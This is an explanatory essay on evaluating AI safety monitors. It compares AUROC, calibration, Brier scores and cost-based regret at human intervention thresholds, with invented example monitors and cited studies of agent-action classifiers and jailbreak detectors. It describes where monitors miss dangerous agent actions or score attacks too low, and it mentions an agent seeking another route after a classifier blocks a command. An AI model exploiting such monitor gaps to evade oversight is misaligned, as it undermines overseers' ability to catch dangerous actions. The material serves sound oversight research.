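# Scoring AI safety monitors at the probability thresholds where humans intervene

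## From a monitor's probability to a human decision

A safety monitor is a program that watches an AI system and estimates how likely each of its actions is to be dangerous. It may read a user's request, a model's reply, or the next command to be run by an AI agent (a model that acts through tools, such as a coding assistant with access to a company's files). When the estimate is high enough, a person steps in or the software stops the action. Developers rely on monitors because AI systems produce far more text and commands than people could read. But monitors also raise alarms over harmless actions and let dangerous ones through. Anyone choosing between two monitors therefore needs a way to score them, and the right score depends a good deal on what people do with the monitor's output.

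### What a monitor puts out, and what happens next

Some monitors are tiny classifiers. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes "probes" that Google DeepMind trained to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They read the internal activations that the Gemini language model computes anyway, so they need very little extra computation. Other monitors are whole language models given instructions. In *HARDE* (2026), a system that checks an agent's tool calls as it makes them, the monitor model receives the user's request, the steps so far and the next proposed call. It returns "allow" or "block" and a suspicion score from 0 (clearly appropriate) to 100 (clearly concerning or deceptive). The free content classifier in OpenAI's *Moderation* documentation gives a score between 0 and 1 for each of thirteen kinds of harm, with a yes-or-no flag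 for each. In OpenAI's example, a frame from a war film is flagged for violence, with a score of 0.86, but not for graphic violence, with a score of 0.38.

A score between 0 and 1 is a probability of harm only if it matches how often actions with that score are harmful. The *HARDE* scale does not ensure that 30 in 100 actions with a suspicion score of 30 are harmful. OpenAI describes its scores as the model's confidence, and warns that policies built on them may need recalibration as it upgrades the model. Hossain, Nipu and colleagues (2026) calibrated *NEXUS*, a monitor for the plans that agents draw up before acting, by rescaling its raw risk score against labelled examples until it roughly matched the share of plans that were unsafe.

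Responses to a high score vary even more than the scores do. The mildest is to keep a record. OpenAI suggests using its moderation scores for logging, routing and review queues, and advises against using them to block content automatically. A monitor can also escalate a case by sending it to a person or to a stronger response. In *Back to Basics*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) study the simplest version, in which an agent's run goes to a human supervisor once its suspicion score passes a cut-off. Kramár and colleagues instead escalate to a large language model. They let a request through when the probe's score is low, flag it when the score is high, and consult the language model about the cases in between. Consulting it on about 8% of requests gave fewer errors than using either the probe or the language model alone.

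A monitor can also block an action. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a classifier can refuse a command, and the agent then looks for another way to do the job. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Claude Code brings in the user after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a misalignment monitor that pauses a task so that the user can review the action. It is similar to the monitor OpenAI runs over its internal deployments. If a program calls the model directly, the task stops instead. The most serious response is a report to the authorities. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how automated systems flag an account and trained reviewers read the material in context. The reviewers may dismiss the case, ban the user or pass it on for deeper investigation, and the company notifies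 the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk to others.

A monitor can use one score to choose among several of these responses. When a plan breaks exactly one critical safety rule, Hossain and colleagues' monitor blocks it if the risk score is at least 0.75 and otherwise asks the user to confirm. When a plan breaks no rule, the monitor still asks for confirmation if the score is at least 0.70.

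### Counting the errors

Suppose a monitor reads 1,000 actions, of which 20 are dangerous. It flags 30 actions, and 15 of those are dangerous. The base rate, the share of all actions that are dangerous, is 2% (20 of 1,000). The true-positive rate (TPR), the share of dangerous actions that the monitor flags, is 75% (15 of 20). The false-positive rate (FPR), the share of safe actions that it flags, is about 1.5% (15 of 980). Precision, the share of flagged actions that are dangerous, is 50% (15 of 30).

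TPR is calculated only from dangerous cases and FPR only from safe ones, so neither changes when danger becomes rarer, provided the cases themselves stay similar. Precision, however, falls. If the same monitor reviews 10,000 actions with the same 20 dangerous ones among them, it still catches 15 but now raises about 153 false alarms, which lowers precision from 50% to 9%. A reviewer then finds a dangerous action in about one of every eleven flagged actions, instead of one of every two.

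Anthropic reports that its Claude Code classifier blocked 0.4% (about 40) of 10,000 tool calls from the company's own employees and missed 17% (about nine) of 52 dangerous actions collected from real sessions. These two rates can't be combined into a precision, the share of blocks that are correct, because Anthropic gathered the two sets separately and the proportion of dangerous actions in real use is unknown. If one action in a hundred were dangerous, about two blocks in three would be correct. If one in a thousand were dangerous, about one block in six would be.

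The same classifier also shows a tradeoff between false alarms and misses. It first applies a quick filter, then examines whatever the filter caught more slowly. The quick filter alone wrongly stops 8.5% of ordinary actions and misses 6.6% of the dangerous ones. Adding the second stage cuts the false alarms to 0.4% but raises the misses to 17%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how bad each kind of error is, which the error rates don't measure.

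### When the score is a probability

The metrics so far depend only on which actions the monitor flags, not on the probabilities it assigns. Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If the monitor in the small example gave each of its 30 flagged actions a 50% chance of being dangerous, it was well calibrated on them, since 15 were. If it had given each of them 90%, it would have flagged the same actions, with the same TPR, FPR and precision, but badly overstated the danger. Calibration isn't sufficient either, because a monitor that gives all 1,000 actions a score of 2% is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish dangerous actions from safe ones.

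A proper scoring rule takes both into account when grading forecasts. scoringrules' *The theory of proper scoring rules* defines it as a rule that gives a forecaster the best expected score for reporting the probability it actually believes. The best-known example is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for danger and 0 for safety and a lower score is better. If an action has a true 20% chance of being dangerous, a forecaster who reports 20% can expect a Brier score of 0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.16. Reporting 0% gives an expected score of 0.20 and reporting 50% gives 0.25, both worse.

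Some sensible-looking scores lack this property. If the penalty is the absolute difference instead of the squared difference, an honest report of 20% has an expected penalty of 0.32, while a report of 0% has an expected penalty of only 0.20. An evaluator using that score would reward monitors for calling every unlikely danger impossible. Infinitely many scoring rules are proper, and two of them can rank the same pair of forecasters in opposite orders, so scoringrules recommends choosing one that matches the evaluator's own idea of a good forecast.

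### Where the threshold comes from

The probability at which a person should step in depends on how bad a false alarm is relative to a miss. Let a false alarm have a loss of c, a miss a loss of 1 − c, and a correct decision a loss of 0. We can make the first two losses add up to 1 because only their ratio matters. If c is 0.2, for example, a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm.

Now take an action with probability p of being dangerous. If the person steps in, they have wasted c in the event that the action was safe, so the expected cost is (1 − p)c. If they let it run, the expected cost is p(1 − c). Stepping in is the cheaper choice when

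(1 − p)c < p(1 − c).

When both sides are multiplied out, the term pc cancels, leaving p > c. The person should therefore step in when the probability of danger exceeds the cost ratio. With c at 0.2 and a 30% chance of danger, stepping in has an average cost of 0.14 and standing back has an average cost of 0.24. At a 10% chance, these costs are 0.18 and 0.08, so the person should leave the action alone.

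In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) trace the choice of c and 1 − c to a 1922 paper by Angstrom on weather warnings. Someone who takes precautions pays C whether or not the storm comes, and someone who takes none loses L if it does. When the storm comes, even the best decision costs C, so the avoidable cost of a miss is L − C. The avoidable cost of a false alarm is C. Dividing both by L gives 1 − c for a miss and c for a false alarm, where c = C/L. If a review takes $50 of staff time and a missed incident costs $250, c is 0.2, so the reviewer should look at anything to which the monitor assigns a probability above 20%.

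Thresholds should therefore be set for each response rather than for the monitor as a whole. Logging an action has almost no downside, so it makes sense at almost any probability. According to Anthropic, a mistaken block in Claude Code usually leads to just one retry by the agent, so a low threshold makes sense there too. Banning a user or calling the police should require a higher probability, because a mistake does much more harm to an innocent user.

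The derivation also assumes that reviewers stop every dangerous action they see, which makes the threshold too low for real reviewers, who miss some. Suppose they stop only half of the dangerous actions that reach them. Each review still costs $50 but saves half as much on average, so the threshold doubles from 20% to 40%. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among routine permission requests. Only 13.6% of them refused it, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Reviewers who know that a monitor has flagged a case presumably look more carefully than these testers, who were clicking through ordinary prompts.

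The rule p > c applies to the true probability of danger, but the person sees only the monitor's score. Flores and colleagues prove that for a calibrated monitor the best cut-off on the score is c itself. If the cut-off rises slightly, the person no longer intervenes in the cases that were right at it. Each safe case among them reduces the total loss by c, and each dangerous one adds 1 − c. These changes balance when the share of dangerous cases at that score equals c, and for a calibrated monitor that share is the score. For a badly calibrated monitor, the best cut-off is wherever the observed share of dangerous cases reaches c, and that might be at a score of 3% or of 90%. Finding that score amounts to recalibrating the monitor, and it requires labelled data that the person may not have.

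Much work on AI monitors sets the cut-off without stating how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. Because human time is limited, Ben-Levi and colleagues fix the share of harmless runs they will send to a supervisor (5% in their tests) and place the cut-off wherever it produces that share. Kramár and colleagues come closer to stating the trade-off by choosing the cut-off that minimises a weighted sum of error rates, with false alarms on ordinary traffic weighted most heavily. A cut-off chosen from a false-alarm budget still implies a relative weight for the two errors. If one in twenty cases scored right at the cut-off is dangerous, whoever set it is acting as though one miss were as bad as 19 false alarms.

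### The expected cost, R(c)

The same two costs give a way of marking a monitor over many cases. Let a person with cost ratio c act on every case that the monitor scores at c or above, and count what goes wrong:

R(c) = c × (false alarms ÷ all cases) + (1 − c) × (misses ÷ all cases).

This is the expected loss per case, which Flores and colleagues call regret. In the small example, the monitor made 15 false alarms and 5 misses in 1,000 cases. If those were the results at a threshold of 20%, then R(0.2) = 0.2 × 0.015 + 0.8 × 0.005 = 0.007. For comparison, never acting would miss all 20 dangerous actions and give a regret of 0.016, while acting on every case would give 0.196. The monitor therefore removes a little over half the regret of never acting.

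This calculation works for any decision rule whose errors can be counted, including Anthropic's two stages. If one action in a hundred is dangerous, as before, the quick filter alone would produce about 800 more false alarms and about ten fewer misses per 10,000 actions than the full system. Dropping the slower second look would therefore be worthwhile only if one miss were worse than about 77 false alarms, which means c below about 1.3%. Some people might well accept that ratio for a command that could wipe a production database, but not for a stray edit.

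R(c) is a curve, not a single number. A more cautious person has a lower c, acts on more cases, and weighs the resulting errors differently, so the same monitor can lead to small losses for one user and large losses for another. Flores and colleagues argue that the common measures of a classifier are all, in effect, averages of this curve that differ only in how much weight they give each value of c.

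### Four monitors and the question in dispute

An invented case illustrates the disagreement. An AI agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 100 are dangerous, a base rate of 1%. Its overseers step in at some probability between 10% and 25%, which is their intervention band. By the cost argument, stepping in at 10% means they consider a miss nine times as bad as a false alarm, and stepping in at 25% means they consider it three times as bad. They can choose among four monitors, each of which sorts the actions into two groups.

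| Monitor | Higher-scored group | Dangerous actions in it | All other actions | Dangerous actions among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,000 actions at 5% | 100 | 8,000 at 0% | 0 |
| B | 200 actions at 30% | 60 | 9,800 at 0.41% | 40 |
| C | 200 actions at 8% | 60 | 9,800 at 0.41% | 40 |
| D | 25 actions at 100% | 25 | 9,975 at 0.75% | 75 |

Monitors A, B and D are calibrated, up to rounding. For example, 5% of A's 2,000 actions are dangerous, as are all 25 of D's. C is a copy of B except that it scores B's 200 actions at 8%, although 30% of them are dangerous. None of the four monitors gives any action a score inside the band, so for any one monitor, everyone whose threshold is in the band acts on the same cases. Real monitors spread their scores out far more, but bunching them keeps the arithmetic short.

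Monitor C's fault is common in practice. Ben-Levi and colleagues classified 1,200 failures that six language-model monitors made on a set of hard-to-detect attacks. In 621 of them, the monitor did not detect the attack. In another 272, it identified the attack but scored it too low for anyone to be called.

Which of the four the overseers should pick depends partly on the kind of decision they face. Flores and colleagues ask whether each case is decided on its own or competes with others for a fixed number of places, as when a team can review exactly 50 cases a day. They also ask whether the evaluator knows the threshold in advance or only roughly. The order of the scores matters when cases compete for places, but if each case is decided on its own, the scores have to be meaningful as probabilities.

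People who evaluate monitors disagree about what a good one should do. Many want it to rank dangerous actions above safe ones. They usually measure this with AUROC, the chance that a random dangerous case scores higher than a random safe one, with ties counting half, which doesn't depend on a threshold. Others want the monitor to be calibrated across the whole scale, so that, for example, 5% of the actions it scores at 5% are dangerous. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) evaluates detectors of jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safety training) at one operating point. It fixes a low false-alarm rate, such as 1%, and measures the share of attacks the detector still catches. A fourth view is that a monitor should have a low R(c) at every threshold in the intervention band, where somebody might act, and that its errors elsewhere on the scale shouldn't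 count.

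## The case for ranking measures such as AUROC

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a monitor ranks cases, regardless of the exact scores it gives them. To draw the curve, an evaluator lowers the threshold from the top of the scale to the bottom and plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate at each threshold. A perfect monitor reaches a true-positive rate of 100% before it raises any false alarms, so the area under its curve is 1. Random scores give a diagonal line and an area of 0.5.

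The area equals the chance that a dangerous case outscores a safe one, so it is easy to work out for the four invented monitors. Monitor A puts all 100 dangerous actions in its higher group, together with 1,900 of the 9,900 safe ones. Each dangerous action therefore outscores 8,000 safe actions and ties with 1,900. Since ties count half,

AUROC of A = (8,000 + 0.5 × 1,900) ÷ 9,900 = 0.904.

Monitor B puts 60 dangerous and 140 safe actions in its higher group. Each of those 60 dangerous actions scores above 9,760 safe ones and ties with 140. Each of the 40 dangerous actions in the lower group ties with 9,760 safe ones and scores below the other 140. Averaging over all 100 dangerous actions gives B an AUROC of 0.793. Monitor C puts the actions in the same order as B, so it also gets 0.793, and D gets 0.625. A has the highest AUROC of the four by a wide margin.

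### What AUROC spares the evaluator

The statistician David Hand, AUROC's best-known critic, began *Measuring classifier performance* (2009) by granting its merits. AUROC is a single number and involves no choices by the user, so two researchers with the same data will get the same answer. This matters when the threshold is unknown, as when a company sells one monitor to a hundred customers and can't ask each of them how bad a miss is.

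AUROC doesn't require calibrated scores either. An evaluator can compare a monitor that gives suspicion scores from 0 to 100 with one that gives probabilities, without converting one scale into the other. Like TPR and FPR, AUROC doesn't change with the base rate. Developers often test monitors on datasets with a far higher share of attacks than real traffic, and an AUROC measured on such a dataset also applies to real traffic if the attacks and the harmless cases resemble the real ones.

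AUROC doesn't depend on the base rate, but it does depend on how hard the cases are, so AUROCs from different studies may not be comparable. Suppose someone doubles the number of safe actions in monitor B's test by adding 9,900 trivial ones, such as listing the files in a folder, and B scores them all at zero. Its AUROC rises from 0.793 to 0.896, although it catches the same attacks. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) warns against directly comparing models on figures from different populations.

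AUROC also isolates the part of a monitor's performance that is harder to fix, because rescaling the scores while keeping their order leaves it unchanged. Anyone with enough labelled data can turn monitor C into monitor B by changing its 8% scores to 30%. But rescaling can't separate the 100 dangerous actions in A's higher group from the 1,900 safe ones, because A gives them all the same score. That takes a better monitor, with new information or better training. Van Calster and colleagues draw the same lesson for medicine, where poor discrimination (difficulty telling the two classes apart) is a sign that a model may need other predictors.

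A review of 32 performance measures for models that predict a yes-or-no medical outcome recommends AUROC as one of four essentials. The others are a calibration plot, a plot of the predicted probabilities for patients with and without the disease, and a measure of clinical usefulness such as net benefit, which weighs true positives against false positives at a chosen threshold. The review also rejects the common complaint that AUROC misleads when the event is rare. It argues that rarity is a property of the population, while the consequences of an error depend on the decision, and AUROC was never meant to measure those consequences. It advises against the usual substitute, the area under the precision-recall curve (recall is another name for TPR), because that area changes with the base rate and ignores true negatives.

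However, Van Calster and colleagues say that no AUROC is high enough to show that a model is useful. Their running example is ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant and had an AUROC of 0.91 in 894 patients. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, but doctors who followed the model would then advise even the patients at highest risk against advanced surgery.

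### Which measures researchers report

Flores and colleagues surveyed 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences, using the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku to find those with binary classifiers and list their measures. AUROC was the most common measure at the Conference on Health, Inference, and Learning, where 78.8% of the relevant papers reported it and 33.6% reported accuracy, the share of cases classified correctly. Accuracy was the most common at the other two, with 55.8% at the International Conference on Machine Learning and 61.3% at the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency. Fewer than 15% of papers used proper scoring rules such as the Brier score.

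These figures show what authors report but not their reasons. A language model's reading of thousands of papers will also contain some mistakes, but the gaps are too large for those mistakes to matter much. If the alternative to AUROC in practice is accuracy, there is a good case for preferring AUROC. Accuracy treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, and at the usual threshold of 50%, monitors A, B and C all flag nothing and are 99% accurate.

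### Inside the intervention band

Monitor A's highest score is 5%, so anyone with a threshold between 10% and 25% escalates nothing and misses all 100 dangerous actions. Monitor B scores 200 actions at 30%, so the same people escalate those 200, catching 60 dangerous actions and raising 140 false alarms. At a threshold of 10%, the expected loss R(c) is 0.0090 for A and 0.0050 for B. At 25%, it is 0.0075 for A and 0.0065 for B. B is better throughout this range, although its AUROC is 0.11 lower.

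A's scores are accurate, so this isn't a calibration failure. An action with a 5% chance of being dangerous isn't worth stopping for someone who considers a miss only nine times as bad as a false alarm. A is the better monitor for someone who considers a miss more than 44 times as bad, because acting on A's 2,000 actions instead of B's 200 catches 40 more dangerous ones and adds 1,760 false alarms.

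The two curves cross at a false-positive rate of about 12%. B has the higher TPR below that rate and A has the higher TPR above it, a much longer range, so A has the larger area. If one monitor's curve were above the other's throughout, the monitor with the higher AUROC would be the better choice at every cost ratio, provided each user set the threshold well. But Hand points out that researchers mostly compare classifiers of similar quality, whose curves are likely to cross. He cites a 1998 comparison by Provost and colleagues in which a single classifier was best along the whole curve on only one of ten datasets. Evaluators of real AI monitors have also found high AUROC alongside poor detection at low false-alarm rates.

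### When the number of reviews is fixed

Ranking measures are best suited to a team that reviews exactly K actions a day, starting with the highest scores, because only the order of the scores determines which actions get reviewed.

Flores and colleagues show that the cost ratio also drops out. If the team catches T of P dangerous actions, it has K − T false alarms and P − T misses, and the total cost is

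c(K − T) + (1 − c)(P − T) = cK + (1 − c)P − T.

When overseers review each monitor's K highest-scored actions, only T, the number of dangerous actions among those K, differs between monitors. The best monitor is therefore the one with the largest T, whether overseers think a miss is three times or thirty times as bad as a false alarm. Precision within the budget (T/K) and recall within the budget (T/P, where P is the total number of dangerous actions) rank monitors identically, because each is T divided by a constant.

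The comparison below shows how A and B perform when the team breaks ties at random. There are 100 dangerous actions in all, so the number caught equals the recall in per cent.

| Reviews | Caught with A | Precision with A | Caught with B | Precision with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 | 5% | 60 | 30% |
| 800 | 40 | 5% | 62 | 7.8% |
| 2,000 | 100 | 5% | 67 | 3.4% |

With 200 reviews, B catches six times as many dangerous actions as A. A overtakes B only at about 1,290 reviews, or 13% of the agent's actions. Choosing by AUROC therefore gives the right monitor for the large budget but the wrong one for the small budget, even though ranking is supposed to be the right thing to measure when the budget is fixed.

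This follows from Hand's formula for the average share of dangerous actions caught when every review budget from zero to all 10,000 actions is equally likely. The average is half the base rate plus AUROC times the share of safe actions, which gives 90% for A and 79% for B. AUROC is thus a sensible summary for a team that has no idea whether it will review 50 actions or 9,000. Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2013), in *When is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve an appropriate measure...?*, accept that AUROC is a consistent measure for screening with limited resources, but doubt that anyone really considers every budget equally likely. A team that knows its budget should instead count the dangerous actions each monitor catches within it.

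Large review budgets can still be reasonable if the reviewer is a machine. Kramár and colleagues sent about 8% of requests to a language model for a second look, and a cheaper model could check more. A system that could check 20% of actions would benefit from using A as its first filter, because A clears 8,000 actions without missing a dangerous one. People can't review at that rate, and long queues tire them.

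### Hand's objection

Hand had a deeper complaint than crossing curves. He asked what AUROC amounts to when each case is decided on its own and users set their thresholds to minimise cost. For a calibrated monitor and a base rate π, the answer is

AUROC = 1 − (average of R(s)) ÷ (2π(1 − π)),

where the average runs over the scores s that the monitor itself gave. In other words, take each action's score in turn, imagine an overseer with exactly that cost ratio, work out the expected cost for that overseer, and average the results.

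For monitor A, 20% of the imaginary overseers have a cost ratio of 5%, because A scored 20% of actions at 5%. Their expected cost is 0.05 × 0.19 = 0.0095. The other 80% have a cost ratio of zero, so they stop every action and their expected cost is zero. The average across all overseers is 0.0019. Dividing this by 2 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0198 and subtracting the result from 1 gives A's AUROC of 0.904 again. For monitor B, 98% of the imaginary overseers have a cost ratio of 0.41% and 2% have a cost ratio of 30%. Their average expected cost is 0.0041, and the same calculation gives B's AUROC of 0.793.

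So AUROC evaluates A and B for two different populations of users, neither of which includes anyone with a threshold between 10% and 25%. Hand compared this to measuring two people with rulers whose units depend on their heights. How bad a missed attack is, relative to a false alarm, depends on the attack and the people it harms, not on which monitor was running.

Real monitors spread their scores more widely, and some of those scores would fall inside the band. But a calibrated monitor's average score always equals the base rate. When 1% of actions are dangerous, the imaginary overseers' average cost ratio is therefore 1%, and an overseer with that ratio considers a miss 99 times as bad as a false alarm. Flores and colleagues see no principled reason to treat the base rate as an estimate of the cost ratio.

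### The replies to Hand

Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, replied that Hand's result assumes users always choose the best threshold. Users often don't, because they may not know it, and the best threshold on test data may not be the best one in use. Flach and colleagues instead drew the cost ratio at random from 0 to 1, and separately set the threshold to the score of a randomly chosen case. Under these assumptions AUROC is coherent, because the distribution of costs is the same for every classifier and the expected loss still falls linearly as AUROC rises.

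It also describes very strange users, whose thresholds have nothing to do with their costs. For the invented agent, with its 1% base rate, the formula gives an expected cost of about 0.245 even if the monitor ranks every dangerous action above every safe one. Never escalating anything would cost 0.005, so these users' expected cost is nearly fifty times what it would be if they switched the monitor off. Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2021), in *Notes on the H-measure of classifier performance*, add that someone who can't match the threshold to the costs should pick the one threshold that is best for the average cost, and has no reason to draw it at random.

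Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2018), in *Threshold Choice Methods*, argue that a model's expected loss can't be calculated until someone specifies how users will turn its scores into decisions. They compared two models on one dataset, averaging over all cost ratios. A naive Bayes model, a simple probabilistic classifier, had the better AUROC (0.79 against 0.67), and a decision tree had the better Brier score (0.24 against 0.33). When users set the threshold equal to the cost ratio, the tree had the lower loss, 0.231 against 0.328. When users instead used the cost ratio to set the share of cases they flagged, naive Bayes had the lower loss, 0.188 against 0.248. The lowest of the four losses therefore came from the model with the worse Brier score. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues prove that AUROC is the right measure for users who choose thresholds by the share of cases to flag.

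The naive Bayes model's probabilities were poor. Its Brier score was 0.33, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by predicting 50% every time. But it still ranked cases well, so the poor probabilities didn't affect users who relied only on the ranking. This is a reason to use AUROC for monitors whose scores nobody has calibrated.

However, the rule about shares works badly when dangers are rare. Under it, someone who considers a miss nine times as bad as a false alarm would flag 90% of cases, and someone who considers it three times as bad would flag 75%. Overseers with these views, who sit at the two ends of the intervention band, would stop at least 7,500 actions to find 100 dangerous ones. The replies establish that AUROC can be a consistent measure of decisions, but not that it is a good one for people who act at a probability between 10% and 25%.

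### What partial AUROC mends

An obvious repair is partial AUROC, which measures the area under only part of the curve. It usually averages the TPR over the false-positive rates that a team could tolerate. For false-positive rates up to 2%, the average TPR is 5% for monitor A, 26% for D and 39% for B. B now ranks above A, which is the right order for these overseers, because A's performance at false-positive rates that nobody would accept no longer counts.

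But someone still has to choose the range of false-positive rates, and the same range can imply very different views of how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm, depending on the monitor. When a team moves from a false-positive rate of 1.5% to 2%, one in 20 of the extra actions it has to review is dangerous with monitor A, and one in 245 with monitor B. Van Calster and colleagues object to partial AUROC for much the same reason, because a minimum acceptable sensitivity (TPR) can correspond to very different decision thresholds. Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2013) accept that partial AUROC can be coherent or incoherent, depending on how the evaluator chooses the range and the thresholds within it.

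Flores and colleagues tried limiting the curve by cost ratio instead. Their version averages the expected cost over the monitor's scores that fall between two chosen thresholds, and it needs calibrated scores. It can't be calculated for any of the four invented monitors, because none gives a score between 10% and 25%. Even where it can be calculated, the weight on each cost ratio still depends on the monitor's scores, and Flores and colleagues recommend against using it.

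B and C put the actions in the same order, so no choice of false-positive range can distinguish them. Both get 39%, but everyone in the band escalates 200 actions when using B and none when using C.

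## The case for average calibration and the full-range Brier score

Monitors B and C differ only in calibration, and in a real medical case such a difference mattered more than ranking. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two models that estimate British patients' ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. On data from two million patients, NICE Framingham ranked patients slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.776 against 0.771 for QRISK2-2011, but it overestimated their risk. At the traditional threshold of 20%, it selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, while the well-calibrated QRISK2-2011 selected 110.

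### What an accurate probability is good for

The main argument for calibration is that people who weigh missed problems against false alarms differently can all use the same accurate probability. A bank that intervenes at 2% and a games studio that intervenes at 40% can use the same monitor with different thresholds. Overseers can also change their threshold without retraining the monitor or collecting new labelled data, for example by lowering it from 25% to 10% after an incident makes them more cautious.

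Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025) formalize this argument in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* They compare the expected loss from acting on a monitor's scores as they stand with the lowest expected loss achievable by reinterpreting those scores. At every threshold, the difference is at most the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between the stated probability and the observed frequency. A low ECE therefore limits the avoidable loss even for users whose thresholds the evaluator didn't anticipate.

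Accurate probabilities can also be combined with other evidence. Suppose one monitor reads an agent's code, another reads its reasoning, and each puts the chance of danger at 30%. With a base rate of 1%, each has found evidence that multiplies the odds of danger by about 42. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, the combined probability is about 95%. That calculation wouldn't work with two suspicion scores of 30 out of 100. The method of combining the probabilities matters, since averaging them would give only 30%. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) notes that an average of calibrated models is generally not calibrated itself.

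A proper score over the full range, such as the Brier score, also rewards a monitor for telling dangerous actions from safe ones. The evaluator doesn't have to guess how bad a miss is, and a developer can't expect to improve the score by moving the probabilities away from the monitor's best estimates. It also gives developers a reason to make the monitor accurate at every probability. Flores and colleagues show that a Brier score restricted to a band of thresholds is still proper, but more than one report can get the best expected score. A monitor could report 1% for an action with a 9% chance of danger and lose nothing on a score restricted to 10–25%. Someone who later wanted to intervene at 5% couldn't rely on that monitor to flag the action.

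### Reliability diagrams and the choice of bins

The usual check on calibration is a reliability diagram. The evaluator sorts cases into bins by score, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and plots the share of dangerous cases in each bin against the bin's average score. Points on the diagonal indicate good calibration. Points above it mean that the monitor understates the danger, and points below it mean that the monitor overstates it. ECE reduces the diagram to one number:

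ECE = sum over bins of (cases in bin ÷ all cases) × |share dangerous − average score|.

For monitor C, 2% of the cases have a gap of 22 percentage points and the rest have none, so its ECE is 0.02 × 0.22 = 0.0044. A, B and D all have an ECE of 0.

This calculation gives each distinct score its own bin. Most real monitors produce too many different scores for that, so the evaluator has to choose the bins, and that choice can change the result. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) plotted the same rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, with 9, 10 and 11 bins and got three very different diagrams. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) measured the ECE of the language model GPT-5.2 on a multiple-choice test and found relative differences of up to about 13% between 10 bins and 20. The model mostly reported a few round numbers, such as 95 and 100, so a small shift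 in a bin's edge moved many answers into a different bin.

Wide bins can hide errors. Suppose C also scored its other 9,800 actions too high, at 0.86% instead of 0.41%. With ten equal bins, all 10,000 actions would fall in the lowest one, where the average score and the share of dangerous actions would both be 1%. The ECE would be 0, even though every score was wrong. Very narrow bins can make calibrated scores look miscalibrated. If each action had its own bin, the share of dangerous actions in each would be either 0% or 100%, and the perfectly calibrated B would get an ECE of 0.016, nearly four times C's real error. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) studies this tradeoff and measures how the bias varies with the sample size and the number of bins.

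No choice of bins solves the problem completely. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, prove that no method can estimate ECE reliably for every possible pattern of errors, however many cases it has, because the true rate of danger might jump up and down between neighbouring scores in ways that no finite sample would reveal. Their alternative, rankECE, sorts the cases by score and multiplies each case's error (outcome minus score) by its neighbour's. These products average out to zero if the monitor is calibrated and tend to be positive if it understates the danger for both neighbours. Their average approximates the squared version of ECE, which is about 0.001 for C. But with 10,000 cases, the estimate is only guaranteed, at 95% confidence, to be within about 0.03 of its expected value. The usual error may be much smaller, but the guarantee is too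 loose to confirm a gap the size of C's.

Rossellini and colleagues instead add up the errors within each possible interval of scores and take the largest total. This measure can be estimated from data, and it still limits the avoidable loss for people who act whenever the score is above a threshold. It lacks ECE's guarantee only for more unusual rules, such as acting on scores between 20% and 50% but not on higher ones.

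### What an average gap leaves out

A, B and D all have an ECE of zero, but in the band, overseers escalate no actions with A, 200 with B and 25 with D. An evaluator who used only ECE would have no reason to prefer any of the three.

C's ECE is only 0.0044, but the error puts 200 actions, including 60 of the 100 dangerous ones, below every threshold in the band. At a threshold of 10%, C's expected loss is 0.0090, the same as never acting, compared with 0.0050 for B. The avoidable loss of 0.0040 is within the limit that Rossellini and colleagues proved, but it equals the monitor's whole benefit. When dangers are rare, even ignoring all of them causes little loss per case, so an ECE that is small compared with 1 can still be large compared with the loss a monitor could prevent.

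A larger calibration error can also be harmless. If B scored its 200 actions at 90% instead of 30%, its ECE would be 0.012, almost three times C's, but everyone with a threshold in the band would still act on the same cases.

Tests of real moderators show a similar gap between ECE and usefulness. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested language models on about 1,400 items, half of them harmful, and compared each model's confidence in its verdict with how often the verdict was right. Of the five models in the main ranking, OLMo-2-7B had the lowest ECE, 0.127, but missed 54% of the harmful items. Gemma-2-9B had an ECE of 0.168 and missed 7.5%, though it also flagged 27% of the harmless items, compared with OLMo's 10%. The overall ECE can also hide large differences between harmful and harmless items. Llama-3.1-8B, which flagged most items, had an ECE of 0.03 on the harmful ones and 0.73 on the harmless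 ones.

Hu also found that much of the miscalibration was easy to repair. Dividing a model's log-odds by a single fitted number, a method known as temperature scaling, cut ECE by a factor of between 2.8 and 6. This left every verdict unchanged, because the models flagged items at 50% and the rescaling doesn't move any score across that line. It would matter a good deal to someone with a lower threshold. OLMo's fitted number was 2.7, which turns a 2% chance of harm into 19%. (A number fitted on data that is half harmful would overstate the danger in ordinary traffic.)

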